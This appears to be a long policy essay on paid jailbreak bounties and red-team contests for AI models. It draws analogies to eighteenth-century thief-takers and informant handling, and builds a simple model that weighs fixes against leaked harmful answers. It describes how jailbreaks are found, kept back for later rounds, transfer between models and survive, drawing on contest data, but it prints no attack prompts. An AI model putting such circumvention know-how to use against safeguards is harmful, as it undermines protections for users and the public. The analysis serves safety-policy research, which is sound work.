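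The lack of a known case is mildly reassuring. Private jailbreak bounties are only a few years old and have admitted fairly few people, most of whom probably care about their reputations. But a company that caught a tester might end the contract quietly, and one whose jailbreak leaked might never learn the source. The HackerOne and Trenchant cases show that people in the same trade will resell secrets when they have access and a buyer, but nobody knows how many others have done it without being caught.

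### Testers who need the next contract

A tester can also be too loyal to the company. Someone who depends on it for future work may hesitate to bring bad news, especially a week before a product launch. Suppose a contract is worth $100,000 a year, and the tester believes reporting an awkward weakness lowers the chance of renewal by 10 percentage points. Reporting then costs the tester $10,000 on average. A fee that stays the same whatever the tester finds does not make up for this loss.

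A tester can favor another party without lying, by stopping the search a little early, leaving a promising idea untried, or describing a serious weakness as a minor one. The company would find this much harder to detect than a false report, because it can rerun only the jailbreaks that the tester submits. The company's logs would help a little by showing how much effort the tester made.

Clymer and colleagues estimate how long safeguards would delay an attacker, and their method is vulnerable to this problem because it assumes that testers have good incentives to succeed. Testers are supposed to push the estimate of risk as high as possible. If they hold back, the safeguards seem to take longer to beat than they really do, and the company may release a model that exceeds its own limit on risk.

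A clean report is therefore weaker evidence of safety when the tester depends on the company for work. Suppose a company sees a 50% chance that its new model has a serious weakness. If an independent tester would find and report it 80% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance to about 17%. If a tester who wants another contract would report it only 50% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance only to 33%, even though it could be worded identically.

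Many companies want to hear bad news, and a red team that never finds anything may not get hired again. The pressure on a tester depends largely on who decides whether to rehire them. Engineers who have time to fix a weakness will usually be glad to learn of it, but an executive who has already announced a release date may not be. A company can ease the pressure by giving that decision to someone who is not responsible for the launch.

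Having several clients also makes a tester more independent. A firm that gets 10% of its income from each of ten AI companies can risk annoying one of them, while a firm that gets 90% from a single company probably can't. But the firm with ten clients also learns things about each that the other nine might want to know.

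## Payment that keeps the problem alive

People paid for each thief, rat or jailbreak they bring in lose that income when none are left. Some bounty hunters have therefore produced more of what they were paid to eliminate, and others have left some to collect later. The buyer can also prolong a problem by ignoring an informant's crimes because the information is useful. AI companies and their testers have some of the same incentives. But unlike a London thief-taker, who could arrange an extra robbery, a tester can only find weaknesses that a company's model already has.

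### Thief-takers in London

In the late seventeenth century England had no police force, and victims of crime often did not prosecute because going to court took time and money and a convicted neighbour might be hanged. In 1692 Parliament offered £40 to anyone who caught and successfully prosecuted a highway robber. For most of the 32 years from 1720, royal proclamations added £100 for robberies on the streets of London, so one conviction there could be worth £140. An artisan's family lived on about £40 a year, as Clayton and Shoemaker (2022) report in *Blood Money and the Bloody Code*. Judges usually divided each reward among several people, most of whom got only a few pounds.

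Thief-takers turned the rewards into a business. Jonathan Wild, the most famous, charged victims to return their stolen goods and had as many as 150 thieves prosecuted between 1714 and 1724. He collected only one reward for a convicted thief, but he could keep charging victims for goods stolen by a thief who stayed free. He could therefore leave most thieves at work, control them with the threat of arrest, and hand some over when it suited him.

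Stephen McDaniel's gang, which invented the robbery blamed on Joshua Kidden, also arranged real ones. In July 1754 it got two youths to rob one of its own members, James Salmon, at Deptford in Kent, according to the local history blog post *Thief-taking and thief-making in Deptford* (carolineld, 2009). Convicting both youths would have brought in £80 from Parliament's reward alone. The Center on Wrongful Convictions says the gang made £140 per case, but the extra £100 ended in June 1752, so by 1754 the usual figure was probably £40.

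Joseph Cox, a high constable in Kent, exposed the plot when the case came to court that August. He arrested McDaniel, Salmon and two others, and later uncovered several of the gang's other conspiracies, according to the history website London Lives. In 1756 juries at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, convicted all four of conspiracy over the Deptford robbery, and McDaniel, John Berry and Mary Jones of murdering Kidden. The court sentenced those three to death, but they were never hanged. Officials may have doubted that the law recognised murder by perjury, or feared what the three would reveal.

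There was probably a lot to reveal. McDaniel and Berry had been involved in a similar scandal in 1747. McDaniel then apparently worked for Henry Fielding, the novelist and magistrate who set up an early detective force at Bow Street, until Fielding dismissed him in 1751. The historian Ruth Paley, quoted by London Lives, argues that Fielding and the whole legal establishment must have known what thief-takers were doing. She thinks officials tolerated them because acting against them risked exposing corruption throughout London's criminal courts.

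It is harder to say how much extra crime the rewards produced. Clayton and Shoemaker found that the Old Bailey tried over two-thirds more people for highway robbery when the £100 reward was available than when it had lapsed. Some of the extra cases may have been staged or invented. Others were real robberies that the victims would otherwise have ignored. Robbery may also have been more common in those periods, since the government offered the reward when it thought robbery was increasing. Clayton and Shoemaker think historians have concentrated too much on corrupt thief-takers and too little on the ordinary victims whom the money persuaded to prosecute. They are probably right that there were many more of these victims than corrupt thief-takers. But nobody can count the staged robberies that fooled the court, because they look like real ones in the records.

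Parliament kept paying after the scandal. The number of £40 rewards rose from about 117 a year in the earlier periods that Clayton and Shoemaker sampled to about 300 a year in the early 1780s. Parliament abolished the automatic rewards only in 1818, because of concerns that they encouraged perjury and made juries reluctant to convict. Judges had provided a partial remedy from the 1730s by letting defence lawyers cross-examine witnesses, a change that Langbein (1999), in *The Prosecutorial Origins of Defence Counsel in the Eighteenth Century*, connects with the danger of false testimony for rewards.

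*A Historical Overview of Informants* (Bloom, 2005) describes a cheaper way that poachers exploited a reward. Under a separate system, a person who reported certain offences could claim part of the fine. A poacher would therefore get a friend to report him, pay the £5 fine, and get the money back from the friend in the alehouse. The poacher was convicted but lost almost nothing, so he had little reason to stop.

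### Rats in Hanoi

In 1902 the French colonial government in Hanoi tried to stop bubonic plague by killing the city's rats. It counted 20,112 dead rats on 21 June alone, according to Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre*. It also offered the public one cent for each rat tail they delivered. Officials then noticed live rats without tails. Some people had cut off the tails and let the rats go so that they would breed and produce more tails. Others were raising rats to sell.

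The historian Michael Vann pieced this story together from archives in France and Hanoi. The records are too incomplete to show how many rats people bred for the bounty or whether the city ended up with more rats than before. They do show that the bounty rewarded the wrong thing. The government wanted fewer rats but paid for tails, and more tails could mean either that the hunt was working or that people had started farming rats.

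In the better-known version of this story, British officials in Delhi supposedly paid for dead cobras, people bred the snakes for the money, and the breeders released them when the payments stopped. Economists named the "cobra effect" after it, but there is very little documentation that it happened, so the Hanoi case is much better evidence.

### Crimes that handlers allowed

Sometimes the buyer knowingly lets the problem continue. Police often have a good reason to do this for a while. An informant in a drug gang who suddenly refuses to handle drugs will not stay in the gang for long, and arresting everyone after the first small sale may let the suppliers escape.

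The US Department of Justice's (2001) guidelines on confidential informants applied to the FBI and several other agencies, and divided the crimes that an informant might commit with permission into two tiers. The more serious tier covered crimes involving large drug deals, a significant risk of violence by other people, or corruption by senior officials. It also covered giving someone an item, service or expertise that they needed for a crime and would otherwise struggle to get, which is close to what AI companies mean by uplift.

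The guidelines also tried to stop these arrangements from lasting too long. An agent had to review each informant's file every year and record how long the same person had been handling the informant. After six years, a committee that included prosecutors had to decide whether to keep using the informant. Someone outside the relationship would then at least consider whether the information still justified what the informant was doing.

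The British Army had no comparable rules for the agent it called Stakeknife. He worked inside the Provisional IRA, the main armed group fighting British rule in Northern Ireland, from the late 1970s into the 1990s. He belonged to its Internal Security Unit, which hunted for informers and tortured and murdered suspects. Police files implicate him in 14 murders and the abduction of 15 other people, according to Operation Kenova's *Final Report*, published in December 2025 after a nine-year investigation.

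The Army met Stakeknife about once a week, paid him tens of thousands of pounds and helped him buy a property. His handlers flattered him by telling him how badly intelligence agencies would miss his reports. They twice flew him out of Northern Ireland on military aircraft for a holiday when they knew that the police wanted him for conspiracy to murder. These details come from the key facts listed in the Police Service of Northern Ireland's statement *Chief Constable Jon Boutcher comments publication Operation Kenova final report*.

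Investigators recovered 3,517 intelligence reports from Stakeknife, but found that the security forces repeatedly did not act on them. Acting on a warning might have saved a victim, but it might also have shown the IRA that it had an informer. In the late 1980s the Army stopped sharing his reports with the police for a time. It suspected that the police had used them to identify a suspect in an officer's killing, which was one of the most obvious uses of the intelligence but could have exposed Stakeknife.

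Stakeknife's defenders claimed he had saved hundreds of lives. Jon Boutcher, who led the investigation until 2023, put the number saved between the high single figures and the low double figures, according to PSNI's *Operation Kenova interim report published*. The Independent reported that he stressed this was "not a net estimate", because it left out the people who died as a result of Stakeknife's work as an agent. Boutcher thought the operation had probably led to more deaths than it prevented.

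This is a judgement, because simple subtraction would be misleading. The IRA might have killed some of the 14 victims without Stakeknife, so subtracting 14 from the number he saved would exaggerate the harm he did. It would also leave out people who died because the security forces ignored a warning in order to protect him. But Boutcher had access to the intelligence files, and his estimate is far more credible than the claim that Stakeknife saved hundreds, which was useful to the people who had run the operation.

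### Training new testers

There is good evidence that paying for jailbreaks brings new people into jailbreaking. Gray Swan's new Arena has beginner challenges that stay open between the main competitions. Participants can earn training certificates, and the best may be invited to work on real tests. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that an undergraduate with no technical background could probably become "pretty competent" without years of experience.

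This doesn't show that anyone has misused the training, and an extra tester is not a harm the way an extra robbery or rat is. The number of experts has not clearly grown, either. Gray Swan's figure of about 15,000 is the number of people who take part in its Discord channel, an online chat group, so it measures interest more than skill. Fredrikson said the number would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep people involved. He also said fewer people are now both able and willing to test the leading models.

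This is because the work has become harder. In Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, skilled testers could usually jailbreak even the best-defended chatbots within about a day. Now the targets are often agents, and setting up an attack on one takes much more technical skill. Fredrikson's company needs new testers, so he has a reason to say that skilled testers are scarce and that the work is easy to learn. Still, if prizes had produced a glut of experts, he would have less need to train beginners.

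A contest that HackerOne ran with Hack The Box, a security-training company, in September 2025 gives some idea of how skill is distributed. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered and 217 solved at least one of the 11 challenges. Of these, 213 solved the easiest challenge, but only 74 solved the last.

Bozdemir and colleagues conclude that basic skills are widespread, because 98% of active players solved the easiest challenge. But they counted a player as active only after at least one success, so the percentage was bound to be high. Of everyone who registered, 42% solved that challenge. Many of the others may never have tried, so the true rate among people who tried lies between the two figures. Half of the active players got their first success within about 20 minutes of opening a challenge, which is better evidence of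 existing skill because they can't have learned much from the contest by then.

Supporters of these programmes reply, reasonably, that people learn jailbreaking in public anyway and that the same training produces defenders. Techniques circulate on social media, companies hiring red teams need people who know how to attack, and Bozdemir and colleagues call for more training so that more people can handle difficult attacks.

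However, the two points are hard to combine. If beginners could easily learn the same things elsewhere, the training does little harm but also adds few defenders. If it teaches rare skills, it adds more defenders but also more potential attackers. Suppose a course trains 1,000 people, and one trained person in 1,000 eventually misuses the skill. If 900 of the trainees would have learned as much without the course, it adds 100 skilled people and, on average, 0.1 attackers. If only 100 would have, it adds 900 skilled people and 0.9 attackers.

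Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage one attacker can do. Having 900 more people who can find weaknesses in shopping agents is probably worth the risk of one who steals money. With biological weapons, one attacker might do more harm than all the others could prevent. Gray Swan's public contest is much closer to the shopping case. It uses models with their safeguards on, in simulated environments, and a person has to supervise any AI agent that takes part. OpenAI seeks people with relevant experience for its biological bounty, so the program may mostly pay existing experts rather than create new ones.

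### Keeping variants for later

A tester who finds one jailbreak may be able to find several others that work similarly, and selling them one at a time can earn more than reporting them together. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, so a tester with five variants had little reason to submit more than one. The other four might still earn a reward in a later round. A tester who kept one until July 2026, when OpenAI doubled the top reward to $50,000, could have tried it on GPT-5.6.

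Let R be the reward in the next round. Let f be the chance that the company's fix for the reported jailbreak also blocks the one the tester kept, and d the chance that, if it survives the fix, the variant becomes worthless for some other reason, such as another tester reporting it first. On average, keeping the variant is worth

(1 − f)(1 − d)R.

If the reward is $50,000, the fix has a 60% chance of blocking the variant, and the tester has a 50% chance of losing it in some other way, the variant is worth $10,000. If engineers understand why the jailbreak worked and block nearly everything like it, the chance of blocking the variant rises to 95% and its value falls to $1,250. A quick patch that blocks only the submitted prompt lets the company close the report sooner, but it leaves the tester with a variant to sell next time.

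Wild's business depended on a similar choice, but he had more control over his thieves than a tester has over a jailbreak. Other people are looking for the same weakness, and a new model may not have it. The company also records every prompt on its testing platform, so a tester who wants to keep a variant secret has to leave it untested or try it somewhere else, and so can be less sure that it works.

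Testers can profit from holding back variants, but so far this is an argument from incentives, not evidence that they do it. A company would struggle to tell, because a variant kept for three months looks the same as one found yesterday. It could run each new jailbreak on the model from the previous round. If several submissions from one person also worked on the old model and resembled that person's earlier report, the company would have some reason for suspicion. But an honest tester who returned to a productive idea would produce the same pattern.

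### Weaknesses left open during a contest

A company that runs a contest has reasons not to fix weaknesses until the contest ends. If engineers block a technique in the second week, people who start in the third week face a harder target, and the company can't fairly compare their results with earlier ones. Contestants who have spent days developing the technique may also feel cheated. The contest also looks more successful if it produces more findings.

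Leaving a model unfixed during a contest does no harm if the contest uses a separate copy, because the company can still fix the public version. It is dangerous when the contest uses the public version itself. The GPT-5.5 bounty, for example, tested the model inside Codex Desktop, a product that people were already using. Suppose a company running a similar programme receives a jailbreak in the third week and waits ten weeks to fix it. If attackers have a 1% chance each week of finding it themselves, they have almost a 10% chance of finding it during the delay. Fixing the model mid-contest and telling participants that the target has changed would be a small inconvenience by comparison.

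As with kept variants, the argument shows only that companies have an incentive. Anthropic did not immediately fix the weakness that Amazon reported in Claude Fable 5, but the delay had nothing to do with a contest, and the eventual fix made the model less useful to programmers. Companies therefore have ordinary commercial reasons to leave a jailbreak open, so an outsider who sees a slow fix cannot assume that a contest caused the delay.

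The Army's reason for tolerating Stakeknife's crimes mostly doesn't apply here. The Army risked losing him as a source if it acted on what he said, whereas an AI company can fix a jailbreak and keep working with the tester who found it. A closer parallel would be a company that left a jailbreak open to see who used it. Watching might reveal a group of attackers and the accounts they control, which a fix would not. But attackers would keep any harmful answers they got in the meantime, and the staff who ran the operation would have an incentive to believe that what they learned was worth the risk.

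In either case, someone outside the team that runs the contest should be able to see when each report arrived, when engineers fixed the weakness, and who decided to wait. Operation Kenova had to reconstruct such decisions decades later, after the Ministry of Defence had destroyed original documents about Stakeknife, including two files recording meetings with his handlers.

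## When a paid search spreads more than it removes

Paying people to look for jailbreaks can do more harm than good, even if the company fixes every one promptly. A fix can stop a technique from working, but testers may still have the dangerous answers they got with it. Whether a search is worth running therefore depends on how much harm the fixes would prevent and how much harm a leak of those answers would cause.

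### A simple model

The model below is an illustration, not a published result, and all its numbers are assumptions. Suppose an AI model has one serious jailbreak that nobody has found yet, and the company pays N testers to look for it. Each tester has a chance s of finding it, and each one who finds it has a chance l of leaking it, on purpose or by accident. If the testers work independently, the chance that at least one of them finds the jailbreak is

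d = 1 − (1 − s)^N

and the chance that at least one of them finds it and leaks it is

L = 1 − (1 − sl)^N.

Without the search, attackers would find the jailbreak with chance a and do harm H. If the company learns of it first, a fix removes a share f of that harm. Let C be the extra harm that leaked content would do, which no fix can undo. The search prevents more harm than it causes when

a·d·f·H > L·((1 − f)·H + C).

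The table compares a small vetted group with a large open contest, assuming that H is 1, a is 0.3 and f is 0.8. With H at 1, a C of 0.5 means the leaked content would do half as much harm as attackers would do with the unfixed jailbreak.

| | Vetted group | Open contest |
|---|---|---|
| Testers (N) | 20 | 2,000 |
| Chance that each tester succeeds (s) | 5% | 1% |
| Chance that a successful tester leaks (l) | 0.1% | 1% |
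| Chance that somebody finds the jailbreak (d) | 64% | Almost 100% |
| Chance of a leak (L) | 0.1% | 18% |
| Net benefit | 0.154 − 0.001C | 0.204 − 0.181C |

The open contest is better only if C is below about 0.28. If C is above about 1.12, the contest does more harm than having no search.

The contest does badly at high values of C because it produces 20 successful testers on average. The company needs to hear about the jailbreak from only one of them, but any of the 20 can leak it. The chance of finding the jailbreak can't exceed 100%, while every extra tester still raises the chance of a leak. A contest with 300 of the same people would have a 95% chance of finding the jailbreak and a 3% chance of leaking it. Its net benefit would be 0.222 − 0.030C, which is higher than the larger contest's for any value of C.

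Among other things, the model leaves out the chance that attackers would have found a leaked technique anyway, so it slightly overstates the harm from a leak. Correcting for this raises the point at which the vetted group becomes better from 0.28 to about 0.34. The model also leaves out the overlap between testers, who read the same posts and try the same tools. Twenty people with similar ideas may be little better than one, so the 64% for the vetted group could be much too high.

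Real AI systems also have more than one jailbreak. A search that finds none can still be useful, because the company learns something about how strong its safeguards are, but the model leaves out this benefit. It also leaves out testers who fail to find a universal jailbreak but still get a few dangerous answers.

### Whether attackers would have found it anyway

If attackers would never have found the jailbreak, paying someone to find it prevents nothing. Nobody seems to have measured how often attackers rediscover jailbreaks, so the best evidence comes from ordinary software flaws.

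*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw. A private team had kept them secret, some for more than a decade. Of the flaws the team was still keeping secret, outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% in a typical 90 days, 5.76% in a typical year, and about 40% over the full 14 years.

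At 5.76% a year, *a* would take about six years to reach the 30% that the model assumes. But the same report contains evidence of faster rediscovery. Ablon and Bogart traced the lifespans of 127 of the exploits, leaving out flaws in software that nobody maintained any more. The average life was 6.9 years, but a quarter became public within about 18 months. At that rate, roughly 17% a year, *a* would reach 30% in less than two years.

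Both rates count only flaws that somebody found and made public. An attacker who found a flaw and used it quietly would not appear in the data, so the true rate could be higher. The security company Flashpoint also objected that nobody outside the project could check the data, and that RAND probably didn't know when the second person had found each flaw. It argued that a researcher could get very different rates by choosing different flaws, and illustrated this with a set of Microsoft flaws that included one found by nine different researchers.

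A larger study, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), found a higher rate. Of the more than 2,600 flaws it covered, 12.7% had more than one independent discoverer. The rate was 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser and 21.9% for its Android phone software. The paper's first version put the overall rate at 15% to 20%, the range Flashpoint's critique quotes. Herr and Schneier (2017) then admitted in *What You See Is What You Get* that many of the duplicate reports for Chrome came from Google's automatic testing software or from one person reporting the same flaw repeatedly.

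The two studies differ partly because RAND's exploits came from specialists who had good reason to search where others did not. The people in the other study were often examining the same popular products at the same time, as testers do in a jailbreak contest. This suggests that contestants will often duplicate each other's findings, but it is weaker evidence about whether a criminal or a terrorist would make the same discovery.

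Severe flaws in well-defended systems are probably the least likely to be found independently by someone else. Flashpoint quotes figures from the bounty platform Bugcrowd that put the rediscovery rate at 16.9% for the most severe flaws and over 25% for the next two levels of severity. Ablon and Bogart cite a 2015 model that put the overlap at 9% for software never tested for security and 0.08% for more secure software. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which describes a model of the trade in unknown flaws, similarly concluded that bounties are especially useful for less mature software. HackerOne sells bounty programmes, so it had no obvious reason to understate their value for mature products.

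This matters for AI companies because their safeguards are improving. If a fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the net benefit would be 0.051 − 0.001C for the vetted group and 0.044 − 0.181C for the open contest. The vetted group would then be the better choice even if the leaked content were harmless. An open contest makes the most sense while safeguards are new and attackers are likely to beat them soon anyway.

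There are two reasons to think a is higher now than these studies imply. The studies all predate the AI tools that have found large numbers of real flaws in projects such as curl, and attackers can use similar tools. Clymer and colleagues also point out that safeguards can become less effective after release as more adversaries attack them. A thousand attackers may find a jailbreak much sooner than the ten years it would take one attacker.

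A high value of a helps the company only if it acts quickly. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. If attackers rediscover jailbreaks about as quickly, a company that takes two months to fix one will be too late to prevent most of the harm it paid to avoid.

### What happened when companies bought software flaws

Buyers as well as sellers can leak a flaw. Kannan and Telang (2005), in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, compared a public body that handles volunteers' reports with a company that pays for flaws and shares them with its clients. They showed that the company could leave the public worse off because it has an incentive to leak flaws. Its protection is worth more to clients when attackers know about a flaw.

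An AI company that buys jailbreaks of its own model has an incentive to prevent leaks, which would harm its users and its reputation. The argument applies better to a company that buys jailbreaks of other people's models and sells testing or protection, as 0DIN does. There is no public evidence that 0DIN has leaked any jailbreaks.

Ransbotham's doctoral thesis, *Acquisition and Diffusion of Technology Innovation* (2008), looked for signs of such leaks in software. It used more than 2.4 billion alerts from systems that watch company networks for attacks to compare two groups of flaws: those from two programmes that paid their discoverers, and those reported without a direct reward. Attackers exploited 153 of the 1,252 flaws in the main sample and were about as likely to exploit the paid ones as the others.

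However, attackers were slower to exploit the paid flaws, which produced about 28% fewer alerts. The evidence for the delay is weak, because attackers exploited only 39 flaws, paid or unpaid, in the first week, but the evidence for fewer alerts is stronger. Paid and unpaid flaws may have differed in ways that made attackers less interested in the paid ones, although Ransbotham adjusted for many such differences, including how hard each flaw was to exploit.

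Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008) reached much the same conclusions in a conference paper. The journal version, *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2012), also reported that paid disclosure reduced the risk of exploitation. All three works used two years of security alerts, apparently from the same source, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence.

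These results make it unlikely that large leaks from the two programmes outweighed their benefits. But they compare flaws that were paid for with flaws that other people found and reported anyway. To decide whether to run a search, a company needs to know what would have happened if nobody had looked, and the results don't show that. Ransbotham also suggested that the programmes may have worked more by restricting who could see the flaws than by paying rewards. An open contest still pays rewards but gives up much of that restriction.

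Sellers may also pass a finding to more than one party. Flashpoint noticed that Microsoft had credited one researcher twice for the same flaw, through two different bounty programmes, and took this as evidence that the researcher had sold the finding twice. Both buyers were trying to protect software, so this probably did little harm. This case doesn't show how often sellers do this, and there is no good estimate of l for jailbreaks.

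The leak rate makes a large difference. If contestants in the open contest had the vetted group's 0.1% chance of leaking, the contest would be better than the vetted group until C reached about 4.4. If 5% of successful contestants leaked, it would be worse even with harmless content.

Buying a flaw also does little good if nobody fixes it. In a simulation by Radianti, Rich and Gonzalez, a legal market that exposed flaws without getting them fixed could leave software less secure than it would be with no legal market.

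### Jailbreaks that work on other models

A software company that fixes a flaw in its own program usually removes the problem. An AI company can fix only its own model, and the same jailbreak may work on other companies' models.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that Gray Swan ran with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI models to break their rules while acting as agents, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The organisers then tried successful attacks on other models. Attacks that worked on the strongest models tended to work on the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer often had the same weaknesses. Some attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the contest.

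Jailbreaks that work on one model often fail on another, though. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, compared how well various methods transferred between models, and the best succeeded about 43% of the time on average. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that success depended on how strong the jailbreak was against the first model and how similarly the two models represented text internally. A technique that beats one company's classifier may therefore fail against another company's, even if the underlying models are alike.

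In a more recent Gray Swan contest, the same attack strategies worked on models from several developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked on 21 of the 41 tasks. Contestants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, so the weaknesses may look more widely shared than they would if people had searched separately.

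Dziemian and colleagues also found that contestants succeeded at roughly the same rate throughout the contest. This bears on an older disagreement between two security experts, which Ablon and Bogart describe, about how common software flaws are. Bruce Schneier thought they were so plentiful that two people would seldom find the same one, while Dan Geer thought they were scarce enough for the US government to buy up most of them. If jailbreaks are plentiful, fixing one will not hinder attackers much, because they can find another.

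The steady success rate is weaker evidence that jailbreaks are plentiful than it looks. The organisers removed only exact copies of attacks on the same model and task, so someone who changed a few words could have the same idea counted again. A few skilled people also had a disproportionate influence on the results. The count may therefore reflect a few people reusing good ideas, which a company could stop with fewer fixes.

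A search can be much less beneficial when jailbreaks transfer between models. Suppose attackers blocked on one model can often use the same jailbreak on another, so the fix removes only 40% of the harm instead of 80%. The net benefit falls to 0.076 − 0.001C for the vetted group and 0.011 − 0.181C for the open contest. The contest is then hardly worth running, even if the leaked content is harmless.

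Telling other companies would help, but it would also spread the technique to more people. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and gave the full data to the British and American government institutes. They published only 95 attacks on Qwen, an open-weight model, that had not worked on any of the closed models. This seems a sensible compromise, but a company won't see an attack that contestants tried only on a rival's closed model, even if it would work on the company's own.

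### How long jailbreaks last

There is little direct evidence on how long a particular jailbreak survives. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a detector that researchers trained on one month of labelled data and tested on the next nine. The detector gradually got worse because attackers changed their methods as developers blocked the old ones. But the change was slow enough for the detector to keep up by regularly retraining on its own judgements. A leaked technique may therefore remain useful, in some form, for months.

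New models are harder to break, and fewer of 0DIN's old jailbreaks worked on each successive Claude model. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but that one model took about 40 times as much expert effort to break for biological misuse as another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) says that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to seven hours for some models. These figures measure how long it takes to find a new jailbreak, not how long an old one keeps working.

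Seven hours is much longer than ten minutes, but it is still less than a day's work for an expert. A skilled attacker would probably find such a jailbreak anyway, so a is close to 1 and a paid search adds little risk. A novice might never find it, and a leak could give them a technique they would not otherwise have had.

Davies reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A developer can use a paid search on an open-weight model to learn what to change in the next version, but f may be close to zero for copies already downloaded. The search is therefore most useful before release.

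### Anthropic's closed and open tests

Anthropic has run both a closed and an open test of its Constitutional Classifiers. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the closed test in 2024, but one team did in the open test in February 2025. Anthropic had changed the system in between, so the difference doesn't show that the larger crowd found something the selected testers had missed.

| | Closed test, 2024 | Open test, February 2025 | New classifiers, 2026 |
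|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Prototype that refused too many harmless requests | Updated version that refused few of them | Redesigned version that refused 0.05% of them |
| Effort | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Over 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One | None |

The prototype in the closed test refused too many harmless requests and was too expensive for ordinary use. The updated version increased refusals of harmless requests by only 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A system that refuses less may be easier to jailbreak. Testers also had to get answers to ten forbidden questions in the closed test, compared with eight in the open one.

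The open test also gave contestants help that an attacker would not have. An automatic grader showed them whether an answer was detailed enough to count, so they could keep improving their attempts. Anthropic says that a real attacker would have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the test, whereas it could have responded to repeated attacks on a public system. Even so, nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, though four participants did in the last two.

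The difference between one success and none could easily be chance. If both systems were equally hard to break, and testers found one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they would still have a 44% chance of finding none in the 3,000 hours of the closed test. The two results therefore don't show that an open contest is better at finding jailbreaks, or even that the second system was weaker.

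They help to check one of the model's assumptions. The open test's 339 participants include only people who passed at least the first question. In total, 13,960 people tried, spending more than 10,000 hours. Four people passed all eight levels, which is about 1.2% of the 339, close to the 1% that the model assumes, but only 0.03% of everyone who tried. The rate is much higher when the target is easier. In the HackerOne and Hack The Box contest that Bozdemir and colleagues describe, about 34% of active players solved the hardest challenge.

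Later results are encouraging. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system introduced in 2026 that checks each answer together with the request that produced it. Anthropic reports that this change alone cut successful attacks by more than half in tests with human attackers. In 198,000 attempts on the new classifiers, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

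Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours is not strong evidence by itself that the new system is harder to break than the one in the open test. If the two were equally hard to break, testers would still have had a 63% chance of finding none. Hours are also a poor measure when testers differ in skill, as AISI's quick success against Fable 5 showed.

### The harm that leaked answers could do

Participants in Anthropic's open test could get harmful content without a universal jailbreak. The questions were about chemical weapons, and 339 people got at least one answer that the grader judged detailed enough to be harmful. If each of them had only a one in 1,000 chance of passing an answer on, the chance that at least one would do so was about 29%. Any of them who wanted to misuse an answer would already have had it.

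The test probably did little harm. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was much less capable than today's models, and a single answer would leave most of the work of making a weapon undone. But running the same test on a model with a dangerous capability could be a bad way to find out whether its safeguards work.

The grader may also have made the answers more useful, because contestants knew which ones had passed. The grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards. Contestants could therefore tell from a pass that the jailbreak had not removed too many of the details, though not that the answer was true.

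Some jailbreaks make the model's answers much worse, which reduces C. Anthropic found that some of them cut its model's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. Others did much less damage, and Anthropic expects attackers to find new ones that preserve more of the model's ability. A contest that rewards accurate answers encourages testers to look for jailbreaks of this kind.

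C will often be smaller than H, because an attacker with a working jailbreak can ask follow-up questions when something goes wrong, while an attacker with a leaked answer has only that answer. But in the model, the vetted group becomes the better choice once C reaches just 0.28, and leaked content could easily do that much harm if it included the one step an attacker could not work out. Many people can also copy and keep an answer long after the technique that produced it has stopped working.

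C is usually close to zero for the attacks on agents in Gray Swan's contests. A successful attack might make a simulated assistant hide an email about a deadline, and nobody can use the result to hurt anyone. The main danger is that the technique will spread, so an open contest can be worth running if the companies fix the weaknesses that contestants find. Biological and chemical contests could get much of this advantage by replacing the dangerous questions with harmless ones that the safeguards treat in the same way.

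## Vetting, secrecy and harmless test tasks

A company can make a paid search less dangerous by controlling who takes part, what participants see and what they may tell others. US federal agencies have had rules of this kind for informants since 1976, but auditors have found that agents often did not follow them.

### The rules for informants

Under the Department of Justice's 2001 guidelines, an agent had to write a report on a possible informant before using them. The report covered 17 factors, including the person's motive, honesty, criminal record and relationship to the suspect, and how far other evidence could confirm what they said. The agent also had to note whether any agency had previously dismissed the person as an informant. If a supervisor approved, the agency registered the informant and kept a file with a photograph, a criminal record check and a list of everything officials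 had promised.

An agent then read out a set of instructions word for word, with a second official as a witness. Informants had to tell the truth, had no immunity, and could face prosecution for any crime the agency had not authorised. Agents had to repeat the instructions at least once a year. A committee that included prosecutors also had to approve informants who were senior figures in major criminal organisations, journalists, or people such as lawyers, doctors and priests who have a legal duty to keep secrets.

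The agents could not exchange gifts with informants, do business with them, or socialise with them more than the work required, and they had to tell informants as little as possible about investigations. An agency could permit an informant to commit a crime only in writing and for up to 90 days at a time, and it could never authorise violence or let the informant instigate a crime.

### What the auditors found

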